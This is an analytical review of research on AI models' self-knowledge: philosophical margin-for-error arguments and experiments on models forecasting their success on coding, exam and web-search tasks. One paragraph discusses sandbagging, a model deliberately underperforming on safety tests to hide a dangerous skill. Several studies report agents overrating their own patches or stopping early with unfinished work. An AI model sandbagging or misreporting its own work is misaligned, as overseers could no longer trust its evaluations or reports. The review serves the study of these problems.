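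Williamson's second defence uses degrees of confidence instead of all-or-nothing belief. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the moment it stops being true, she will still be almost as confident of it as she was a millisecond before. On this view, because she is nearly that confident of something false in a nearly identical case, she did not know that she felt cold even a millisecond earlier, when it was true.

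Berker thinks this asks too much. He imagines someone whose confidence that she feels cold falls as the feeling fades, and drops below the level needed for belief just as she stops feeling cold. Her beliefs seem to him as reliable as they could be. He compares her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes colour instantly, but people can still be right to rely on one.

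In reply, Srinivasan describes a woman watching a full glass drain. The woman counts as believing that the glass is at least half empty once she is 80 percent confident, and she reaches that level at the exact moment the claim becomes true. Just before, when it was still false, she was 79 percent confident. Srinivasan argues that someone so ready to rely on a falsehood does not yet know the truth a moment later. Srinivasan concedes that this reply may not work if feeling cold is just believing that one feels cold, because there would be no separate fact for the belief to track.

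De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the objection from a built-in link applies again to knowledge of one's own beliefs. On several accounts of self-knowledge, people find out whether they believe that it is raining by considering whether it is raining, so the belief about the belief is based on the belief itself. A person's confidence that she holds a belief might jump from zero to certainty when the belief forms. She would then have no confidence in a falsehood just before that point.

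The other possibility is that the two levels of confidence always match. De Rizzo compares this to a device that displays a thermometer's readings. The reading is always about to change, but that does not make the display unreliable, because the display changes with it. He accepts that the evidence for either possibility is inconclusive.

None of this shows that ability is luminous. Whether a model solves a programming task at least half the time depends on what happens when it runs, and believing that it can does not make it so. The belief might have some influence, for instance if a model that expects to fail gives up early. But it is one cause among many, and an experimenter can remove that influence by collecting the forecast from a separate copy of the model. Because there is no built-in link between belief and ability, Srinivasan's first defence, based on dispositions, is enough, and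 the dispute over degrees of confidence doesn't need to be settled.

Another of Berker's objections also does not carry over to a model's beliefs about its ability. He points out that if a person could always have kept a belief for one more small step, the steps add up to a possible case in which she feels as hot as the centre of the sun but believes that she feels cold. He doubts that such a being could exist. In the parallel case, a model believes it can do tasks that it almost always fails, and studies often find this. Qwen3-8B, for instance, was badly overconfident on the obscure factual questions that it nearly always got wrong.

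De Rizzo's argument applies more naturally to a different claim, that the model is *confident* it can do a task. If that claim came directly from the internal state it describes, the model could always be right about its confidence and still be wrong about its ability. But it is uncertain whether such claims do come directly from that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study of how a model distinguishes names it knows from names it does not, and concludes that models can answer questions about their own knowledge with separate circuits, without examining their own internal activity.

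Critics can still object to applying the argument to ability in two ways. They can deny, as some philosophers do, that knowledge requires safety, or they can question whether neighbouring tasks are similar in the way the argument needs. One can answer the first objection without using the word "knowledge", by counting how often a judge with limited precision gets the answer wrong.

### A yes-or-no verdict and a stated probability

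Suppose a model estimates its chance of success on each task with a random, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. It says it can do the task whenever the estimate is at least 0.5. On a task with a true success chance of 0.55, the estimate falls below 0.5 about 31 percent of the time, and the model wrongly says it can't do the task. The table also gives the error rates for models whose estimates are twice as precise and half as precise.

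| Success chance | Wrong verdicts, standard deviation 0.05 | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.70 | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.80 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 7% |

The model in the middle column can give verdicts that are right at least 95 percent of the time only when the chance of success is above about 0.66 or below about 0.34. The range between those values is its margin for error, which is about half as wide for the more precise model and twice as wide for the less precise one.

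The model's stated probabilities do not get worse in the same region. If it reports its estimate, the expected excess error is 0.01 at both 0.55 and 0.70. When the success chance is one half, "about 50 percent" is an accurate answer, and Williamson's argument does not rule it out. A model could also know that its chance is between 30 and 70 percent, because an estimate with this error will be within 20 points of the truth 95 percent of the time. That range has limits too, so the claim would be hard to verify for a task with a success chance of 69 percent.

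A model's verdicts about its ability are unreliable near the cut-off for "able," wherever that cut-off is set. If "able" meant succeeding at least 80 percent of the time, the unreliable verdicts would cluster around tasks with an 80 percent success rate, and verdicts on tasks with even odds would almost always be correct. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect excess error to peak at the capability frontier or to rise steadily with difficulty, and whether either happens has to be tested by measurement.

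A more cautious model is right more often when it says yes, but it also misses more tasks it can do. *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge* (Egré, 2006) distinguishes two senses of reliability. A belief is safe if one avoids false beliefs in similar cases, and robust if one also tends to reach true beliefs in them. Suppose the model in the example says yes only when its estimate is at least 0.7. Its verdicts become safer, because it will say yes to a task with a success chance of 0.49 less than 2 percent of the time. But they also become less robust, because it will fail to say yes to 84 percent of the tasks with a success chance of 0.6, all of which it can do by the original definition.

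Averaging several estimates can also narrow the margin. Averaging five independent estimates, the number that *Blind Spots* collected for each task, would reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.045 and the share of wrong verdicts at a success chance of 0.55 from 31 to 13 percent. But averaging reduces only the error that varies between estimates, so it doesn't help if the model misjudges a task in the same way every time.

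Some tests, such as *AwarenessBench* (2026), ask for the kind of claim that the argument limits. The model first answers a question and is then asked, in a separate turn, whether it was able to answer correctly, yes or no. Near the boundary, scoring these verdicts against single answers reveals little about how well a model knows its own ability. If the chance of success is 0.55, a model that always gives the correct verdict will say yes every time and match the outcome in 55 percent of cases. The model with the error of 0.1 would match it in 52 percent, and a coin toss in 50 percent.

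### When similar tasks have very different success chances

The row of 901 tasks was smooth by design, but real tasks are less orderly. On most of METR's tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If a model's success chance jumped straight from 95 percent to 5 percent, no task would lie near the line.

Some models do have many tasks that they neither reliably pass nor reliably fail. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work for AI agents, ran each agent eight times on 25 tasks. The agent built on an Opus model from Anthropic never fully passed eight of the tasks, always passed six, and had mixed results on 11. The agent built on Google's Gemini had mixed results on 19 and passed no task all eight times. Some of these mixed results may still come from tasks where the agent's chance of success is far from one half.

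One can also build a nearly smooth row of tasks from a single long task by cutting attempts off at a token limit and lowering that limit one token at a time. If the agent does not know about the limit, the limit will not change how it works. Each reduction then lowers the chance of success only by the probability that an attempt would have finished correctly at exactly the token removed, which should be tiny when attempts run to many thousands of tokens. One could give a separate copy of the model the task and the limit, and ask it whether the agent will succeed at least half the time. So even a model whose abilities vary greatly from task to task faces boundaries that it cannot locate exactly.

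When a model's ability is uneven, tasks it cannot tell apart can have very different success chances, which would not happen if its ability varied smoothly. Suppose two repairs to a code base look the same to the model, but its success chance is 95 percent on one and 20 percent on the other. It will tend to give the same verdict on both. If it says it can do both, it is right about the first and wrong about the second, so it does not know that it can do the first, even though its success chance there is far from one half. Giving a probability instead does not solve the problem, since the best single forecast for the pair, 57.5 percent, is 37.5 points off for each repair.

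If the model can detect the difference between the two tasks, they are not similar in the relevant sense, so the margin premise does not apply between them. The numbers 7 and 8 are neighbours, but anyone who can test for primes can know that 7 is prime and 8 is not. In his discussion of prime numbers, Egré argues that what counts as a similar case depends on the standard used, such as the amount of calculation needed. Similarly, a model could know exactly where its ability ends if the boundary coincides with something visible in the task, such as the need for a tool it does not have.

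Uneven ability can make it easier or harder for a model to predict its own success, depending on whether its estimate responds to the features that determine success. If it doesn't, the model can be badly wrong about tasks it nearly always solves as well as tasks at the limit of its ability.

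## Can models tell in advance which coding tasks they will solve?

Models can predict to some extent which coding tasks they will solve. When Barkan and colleagues asked models from three companies to predict their success on short programming tasks, most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve than to the ones they failed. But every model overestimated how many it would solve.

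### Forecasts for 1,140 Python tasks

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems. Each gives the model a function's name and inputs, a description of what the function should do, the libraries to import and an example of its use. Automated tests then check the model's code.

For each task, the researchers sent the model two separate requests. One asked for the code. The other presented the problem, told the model not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to get it right in a single attempt, with only a percentage as the reply. This request also warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers wanted to encourage careful estimates without telling the models outright not to be overconfident.

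The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero for Claude Opus 4, the Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5, and GPT 5.1, because these models could otherwise have drafted the function in their hidden reasoning and rated the draft.

The researchers then ranked the models within the Claude, GPT and Llama families by capability, measured as their average score on four benchmarks. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before it, but overconfidence showed no trend among the GPT or Llama models. AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it solves from those it fails, also seemed to rise with capability only in the Claude family. However, the Claude models started from a lower AUROC, and most of them still separated the tasks less well than several GPT and Llama models did.

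The fall in Claude's overconfidence is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. If a model and its successor both predict 85 percent success on average, but the successor solves 10 percentage points more of the tasks, overconfidence drops by 10 points although the average forecast is the same. BigCodeBench is also one of the four benchmarks used to order the models by capability, so the order partly reflects success on these same tasks. The AUROC trend is better evidence, because solving more tasks does not in itself make a model better at ranking tasks by its chance of solving them, but the trend rests on a handful of models from one company.

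The researchers also compared each forecast with only one outcome, so one can't work out what AUROC an exact forecaster would have reached on these tasks.

Some researchers worry that a model could deliberately score below its true ability on a safety test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Barkan and colleagues point out that to hit a chosen score, the model would have to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would fail some of the questions it meant to get right and score below its target, by a margin they think testers could probably detect.

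### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a reason to turn tasks down. The prompt cast the model as a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had one attempt to write the code, earning a dollar if the code passed every test and losing one otherwise. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. The reasoning budget was again zero.

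To build the sequences, the researchers found the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. They then listed all 2^9 = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine places and filled each place with a random task of the right kind. (GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the set, so for these two they swapped out any task that did not fit.) As a result, exactly half of the contracts at each place were solvable. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would break even on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

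Over the nine contracts, GPT 4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but its stated probabilities and the share of contracts it accepted barely changed, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, and its stated probabilities fell only modestly, so it remained highly overconfident. But it became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose as a result.

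A model's profit depends on how many contracts it accepts as well as on how well it ranks them. When half the contracts are solvable, the expected profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts the model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. Suppose a model ranks 100 contracts by confidence, 50 of them solvable. If it accepts the top 95, it might take on 49 that it can solve and 46 that it can't, for a profit of $3. If it accepts only the top 50 in the same ranking, it might take on 35 that it can solve and 15 that it can't, for a profit of $20. Sonnet 3.5 mostly learned to be more selective, without getting better at telling which contracts it could solve.

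AUROC improved a little for most of the other models between the first contract and the ninth, but it got worse for several smaller models. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also made much larger profits by the ninth contract, mainly because they declined more contracts. More capable models tended to learn better, but Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Every model's average stated probability of success was above 50 percent, even though half of the contracts were unsolvable. Part of the reason may be that a model receives results only for the contracts it accepts. In the example above, the model that accepts the top 50 succeeds on 70 percent of them, so its record overstates how easy the typical contract is. This explanation does not apply to a model that accepts nearly every contract, because about half of the results it receives are failures.

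The prompt also told the model to remember past failures, and explained that accepting a contract and then failing meant it had been overconfident and should be more judicious. The experiment therefore shows that some models can follow this advice when they have a record to apply it to, but not that they would learn the lesson unprompted. Several models did not learn it even with the prompt.

### Sensible decisions from inflated estimates

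A model could make poor decisions because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model accepted contracts when its stated probability of success was above a cut-off and declined the rest. They let the cut-off vary with the model's running profit, since a contractor who is losing money might reasonably behave differently. For every model, the best-fitting cut-offs reproduced nearly all of its decisions.

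A model's cut-off also shows how heavily its decisions weigh losses against gains. Someone who cares only about average profit would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. If a model with no profit or loss so far starts accepting at 70 percent, a 30 percent chance of losing a dollar cancels out a 70 percent chance of gaining one, so the loss counts about 2.3 times as much as the gain. All the models gave losses more weight than gains. This helps explain Sonnet 3.5's behaviour, because if many of a model's estimates sit just above a high cut-off, a small drop in confidence moves many contracts below it.

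Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, and that inflated estimates led to the poor results. Their evidence includes a curve, derived for each model, showing how much it values each level of profit. They note that the curve always rises, as it should for a rational agent, but their method guarantees this. At a cut-off of p, it makes each extra dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the one before, and that ratio is positive for any p between 0 and 1.

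Checking whether a cut-off on a model's probability estimates reproduces its decisions is a more informative test, because the cut-off can fail to do so. The test has two weaknesses. First, if a model accepts almost every contract, a very low cut-off will reproduce nearly all its decisions whatever its estimates are. Second, the models had to write the probability and then the decision in the same reply, so the number may have influenced the decision simply because it came first. A stricter test would collect the estimates and the decisions in separate conversations.

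### An even mix of tasks is not an even chance on each

The contracts' overall success rate of one half doesn't show that they were at the limit of the models' abilities. The set included only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, so the chance of success on most of them was probably close to 100 percent or zero. Some tasks at the limit of a model's ability will still have been included, but only where that model's result happened to match all the others'.

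If every contract had a success chance of exactly one half, an exact forecaster would only break even, because accepting and declining would be worth the same on average. The 50 cents a perfect forecaster can earn in this experiment comes entirely from telling two very different kinds of task apart.

The selection also left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which make up 59 percent of BigCodeBench. To forecast well on those tasks, a model would need to know something about its own abilities, whereas a general sense of which programming problems are hard could be enough for the contracts. The experiment therefore measures how well models recognize clearly solvable and clearly unsolvable tasks when the stakes are explicit, but it provides little evidence about whether their forecasts get worse on the tasks in between. The first experiment covered all 1,140 tasks,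 but it didn't include repeated attempts, so it can't isolate the tasks at the limit of a model's ability either.

### Learning from feedback that may be wrong

The contractor always learned the true result of its work. Feedback from users is less reliable, since they may accept a wrong answer, question a right one, or say nothing. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can form an accurate picture of their strengths and weaknesses from such feedback, mostly using exam questions rather than code.

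Eighteen models from seven families answered multiple-choice questions in 50 sessions of 50 questions each, drawn from 20 school, university and professional subjects. A simulated user, played by a language model that had the correct answers, responded to each reply. On three subjects in which the user was an expert, it was told to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. On the others, it was told to accept right answers and either express uncertainty about wrong ones or accept them too. The model being tested then estimated its accuracy in each subject.

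Yin and colleagues scored these estimates as 1 minus the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy across subjects, so a perfect score is 1. They call the score *capability boundary fidelity*, although it is based on accuracy by subject and does not identify questions near the limit of a model's ability. They compared several conditions, including a constant estimate of 50 percent for every subject, estimates the model made without seeing any history, and estimates it made after reading the session's questions and feedback. The table gives the results for five of the 18 models. The third column shows how far the estimates made without history were above or below the model's actual accuracy.

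| Model | Actual accuracy | Average error, no history | Score, constant 50% | Score, no history | Score, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 points | 0.570 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 points | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.414 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 points | 0.582 | 0.742 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 points | 0.642 | 0.797 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 points | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.732 |

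Without any history, 14 of the 18 models did better than a constant estimate of 50 percent. Reading the feedback made the estimates worse for 15 of the 18, all except Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus.

Unlike the models in the coding experiments, many of these models underestimated themselves. All ten models with an accuracy above 85 percent did so, while seven of the eight below that level overestimated themselves. This pattern resembles the hard-easy effect in people, and the two share one cause, which is that a model that answers 93 percent of questions correctly has little room to overestimate itself. The pattern is a reason not to treat overconfidence as a fixed trait, because the same model may underestimate its score on an exam and overestimate its chance of repairing a code base.

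Even a model that knew its exact chance of success in each subject would not average a perfect score. A session has only two or three questions per subject on average, and the target is the model's accuracy on those few answers, which depends partly on luck. For example, if a model has a 93 percent chance on each of three questions in a subject and correctly states 93 percent, its expected score for that subject is about 0.89. GPT-5.5's score of 0.858 without any history is therefore close to the best one could expect, and a model could reach it by stating a high figure for every subject without knowing how its subjects differ.

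Other results also suggest that the differences between subjects are hard to learn from a single session. Yin and colleagues compared five statistical methods for estimating accuracy from the feedback. On 14 of the 18 models, the best method used the overall share of positive feedback as the estimate for every subject. In a separate test, they used results on the first four questions in each subject to predict results on the next four, which the models had not yet answered. Separate estimates for each subject beat a single overall estimate in only two of six set-ups.

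To find out what goes wrong, the researchers gave the models their true accuracy by subject, and all 18 reported it back perfectly. They also gave three models a complete, correct record of right and wrong answers on 398 questions and had them do the counting. GPT-5.5 scored 0.989, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.995 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.835. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the first two fell to 0.715 and 0.760, while Qwen2.5-7B rose to 0.886, perhaps because its counting errors and the false labels partly cancelled out.

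Yin and colleagues pooled all of a model's sessions and counted the positive responses in each subject. The average score was 0.852. Correcting the false labels raised it to 0.886, and filling in the missing ones as well raised it to 1, which is guaranteed when the count uses every true result. Missing feedback therefore lowered the score more than false feedback did, and it may be the bigger obstacle to a model learning its limits from ordinary use. But these users were simulated, and real people may withhold feedback or make mistakes in other ways.

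### Reasoning switched off, and older models

The clearest limit of the coding results is that the researchers switched reasoning off. Leaving it on could improve the forecasts, but it would also change which tasks the model solves, so the effect on overconfidence is hard to guess. When Barkan and colleagues did allow reasoning on longer software repairs, the reasoning models predicted success no better than the others.

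The wording of the prompts could also affect the estimates. Barkan and colleagues used one prompt for the first experiment and another for the second, so it is unclear how much the numbers would change if the question were less ominous. The probabilities might also fail to reflect whatever guides a model's behaviour, although the link between estimates and contract decisions gives some reason to think that they do. The experiments had no human comparison because the researchers considered it too expensive to have people attempt long coding tasks.

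Barkan and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, but their models date from 2024 and 2025. There appear to be no published experiments in which models released in the second half of 2026 predict their own success on coding tasks before starting. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected forecasts from newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a mix of tasks that included coding, but the forecasts were of how long the work would take. In *Blind Spots*, every model was overconfident before attempting command-line tasks. The smallest gap between predicted and actual success rates, for GLM-5.2, was 13 points on one of the two test sets.

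The closest evidence from a more recent leading model comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model gave the other 87 a mean probability of 61.7 percent and settled nine of them (10.3 percent). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50 percent every time.

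The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, compared with five of the other 70. Its success rate on the top-rated problems was more than three times its rate on the rest, though still less than one in four. With nine successes, however, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, and the successes were not independent, since the model settled two linked problems with one line of argument and three with another.

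The overconfidence was this large partly because the model listed only conjectures it rated at 50 percent or higher, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated. Khaitan and colleagues also let the model work on the problems for about three weeks with web search and parallel copies of itself, without a fixed budget, so the results do not measure its chance of success under set conditions. Even so, as in the coding experiments, the model's probabilities were far too high but contained some information about which problems it would solve.

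## Do agents judge their chances better during and after the work?

In the main experiments on long tasks, agents' estimates of their own success stayed too high almost throughout. The estimates got better at separating successes from failures only for some models, or only at the very end. This happened even though agents learn things during a task that should improve their estimates, such as whether the bug was where the issue report suggested and whether the first fix worked.

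If an agent's stated probabilities are calibrated at each stage of the work, their mean over many tasks always equals the overall success rate. Suppose an agent will solve 40 of 100 tasks. At the start it might state 40 percent for every task. Once it has finished, it might state close to 100 percent for the 40 it solved and close to 0 for the other 60, and the mean is still about 40 percent. The estimates should spread apart during the work without changing the mean. If the mean steadily rises or falls, it can match the success rate at one moment at most.

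### An estimate after every tool call

After their experiments on forecasts made in advance, Barkan and colleagues ran ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They counted GPT 5.1 with reasoning off and on as two models. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task but rarely used them all. The researchers asked the agent to estimate its chance of success after every call and again after submission, and told it that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not its success on the task.

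If an agent submitted early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the remaining calls. The AUROCs at call 1 and call 60 therefore cover the same tasks, and a change between them cannot come from easy tasks dropping out.

All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident.

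The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early calls and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Confidence in the solved tasks then had almost no room left to rise, so confidence in the failed tasks caught up. For example, suppose an agent starts at 70 and 80 percent confidence on two tasks it will solve and at 70 and 75 percent on two it will fail, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. After ten calls, it is at 90 and 95 percent on the solved tasks and 75 and 80 percent on the failed ones, so AUROC is 1. By the end, it is at 95 percent on all four, and AUROC is 0.5.

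The experiment does not show why confidence rises on a failing task. One likely reason is that the agent still finds a plausible cause, edits the code and sees no error message, just as it would on a task it solves. The tests that decide the outcome run only after it submits.

AUROC rose during the work for every OpenAI model except GPT 5.1 with reasoning on. GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning ranked the tasks significantly better in their estimates after finishing than in their estimates after the first call. Several Sonnet models also improved markedly when they reflected on their submitted answers, but these estimates were not significantly better than their first ones.

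The reasoning models did about as well as the other models or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better because they thought reasoning training encourages calibrated confidence and changes of course. The study did not isolate the cause, but extra thinking helps only if the agent has evidence to think about, and no model could see the results of the final tests.

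### Work judged in the conversation that produced it

Barkan and colleagues' agents rated their work in the same conversation where they did it, which seems to make models lenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write a patch (a set of code changes) for SWE-bench issues and rate its correctness from 0 to 10. AUROC was 0.99 when a model rated its patch in a fresh conversation, with the patch in the user's message. It was 0.92 when a follow-up question asked the model to rate the patch it had just written, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

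The ranking got worse because ratings rose most for incorrect patches. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect, so the leniency seems to come from how the conversation presents the work. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the leniency. This fits Barkan and colleagues' result for reasoning models and may be part of the explanation.

### A fresh copy as the judge

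Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of the same model make the estimates in a separate conversation. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. Each model attempted every task once. The researchers asked for estimates before, during and after each attempt. They also asked for another estimate after the attempt, with an instruction to look for bugs first. The table leaves out the estimates made during the attempts and gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets where the paper reports them.

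| Model and overall success rate | When asked | Mean stated | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 35 points |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 42 points |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 30 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 77 points |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 66 points |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 53 points |
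| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 38 points |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 37 points |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 24 points |

All three models were overconfident by 20 points or more each time. Before the work, they agreed on 87 percent of the tasks about whether an attempt would pass, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right, so a second opinion from another company's model would have added little.

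The evidence on ranking is much weaker, because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks and the intervals are wide. For all three models, the estimates made before the attempt ranked the tasks better than the ordinary estimates made after it, even though the earlier estimates were based on less information. None of these differences is statistically significant. If both kinds of estimate were equally good and the three comparisons were independent, the earlier estimates would still rank the tasks better for all three models about one time in eight.

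On a sample of 25 patches, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's work as well as their own, so favouring their own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT's mean estimate of the chance of success was 74 percent for its own patches and 51 percent for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72 percent for its own and 91 percent for GPT's.

### Doubt that does not separate success from failure

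When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the attempts, confidence fell for all three models as the work went on.

| Model | Mean stated at 25%, 50%, 75% of steps | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence dropped on 97 percent of Claude's attempts and 71 percent of GPT's, whether or not they were going well, a pattern the paper calls "cold feet". Mean confidence on successful attempts stayed within 5 points of the mean on failed ones throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the attempts that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed, so a larger drop was weakly associated with success.

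Claude's overconfidence went from 31 points at the first checkpoint to 10 at the second and −10 at the third, but this doesn't show that its judgment improved. Its mean estimate fell from 58 to 17 percent, so it had to pass the success rate of 27 percent at some point, and the AUROC shows that Claude was no better at telling good attempts from bad ones when it did. One possible explanation is that the judge marks attempts down for being unfinished, which would lower every estimate by a similar amount.

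A model's doubts can also fail to lower its confidence when they should. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It measured a model's confidence in its final answer just before and just after each point where its written reasoning expressed doubt, and confidence did not consistently drop. In one case, a model rated its confidence in a wrong answer 9 out of 10 after reasoning full of self-corrections.

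### How a finished patch can mislead its judge

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the judge, which then assesses whether the code looks reasonable instead of how hard the task is. Failed patches often look reasonable. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the judge gave a 45 percent chance of success, because the agent would need the browser engine's exact name for the setting and had nowhere to look it up. The judge of the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82 percent chance, but the patch failed. The earlier judge had identified a real gap in the agent's knowledge, which a patch that looks complete can hide.

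One illustrative case cannot show how common this is. Besides anchoring, another possible explanation is that the judges could not run the code. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents' own reasoning failed to identify the error in 76 percent of cases. The agents still solved 72 percent of their tasks because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake. Kaddour and colleagues' judges had no such help, so their results apply to review by reading. A judge that could run tests might do much better.

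That difference makes it harder to interpret the near-perfect AUROC that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh conversation, because they also asked for a rating of the patch as written. Their tasks came from the older SWE-bench, and the models wrote each patch in a single step from the relevant files. Such patches may fail in more obvious ways than patches an agent has worked on for several minutes.

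An agent also makes an implicit judgement about its work when it decides to stop. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, examined 124 runs that agents ended before their budget expired. The average score when they stopped was 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, 0.42 for MiniMax M3 and between 0.22 and 0.39 for the other models. In the runs it calls false finishes, the agent had done most of the task and stopped with substantial time left, even though its work did not yet pass the hidden checks.

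### Asking for bugs

Telling the judge to look for bugs before giving an estimate produced the lowest calibration error for all three models, as the first table shows. One example is a patch for the online catalogue OpenLibrary, whose search results were missing an identifier. The ordinary judge estimated an 85 percent chance of success because the patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The judge looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and it estimated 25 percent. The patch failed. Looking for bugs raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents per task.

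Lowering all of an overconfident model's estimates by the same amount improves its calibration but doesn't help it distinguish patches that pass from patches that fail. To check whether the bug-finding prompt did only this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much it lowered the estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on those that failed, a nearly uniform shift. The researchers then corrected GPT's ordinary after-the-fact estimates with Platt scaling, which uses known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. This reduced the calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug-finding prompt.

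That figure is probably too good to hold up on new tasks. Even a forecaster that correctly gave every task a 35 percent chance would typically miss the success rate on 100 new tasks by about 4 points by chance. The researchers may therefore have fitted and tested the curve on the same outcomes. Still, the corrected estimates would almost certainly miss by less than 30 points on new tasks of the same kind. As with Qwen3-8B's forecasts for obscure factual questions, most of the gain would come from moving the estimates close to the success rate.

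For the other two models, the prompt lowered the estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude), as expected if the judges were finding real bugs. AUROC also rose for both models. But neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

Combining estimates also affected calibration and ranking differently. Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work gave a calibration error of 32 points, compared with 42 for the after-work estimates alone. Taking the higher of the two gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but made both models' estimates more overconfident.

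Correcting confidence scores with past results also depends on the new tasks resembling the old ones. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested Platt scaling on three kinds of code revision. Fitting one curve to all cases could bring the calibration error below 8 points for two kinds, but the error generally stayed above 14 points for the third. The paper attributes this to greater variety in the third kind's errors and recommends fitting separate curves to clusters of similar cases.

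### Confidence during long web searches

Estimates made at the end of the work were much more informative in research tasks, where an agent searches the web for the answer to a hard question. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which require persistent browsing, and on text questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

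Halfway through the attempts, mean confidence was 77 percent, but only 31 percent of the attempts succeeded. At completion, mean confidence was still 65 percent, and the calibration error had fallen from 46 points to 34. At both stages, the error equaled the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so no confidence bin was underconfident enough to offset the overconfidence in the others.

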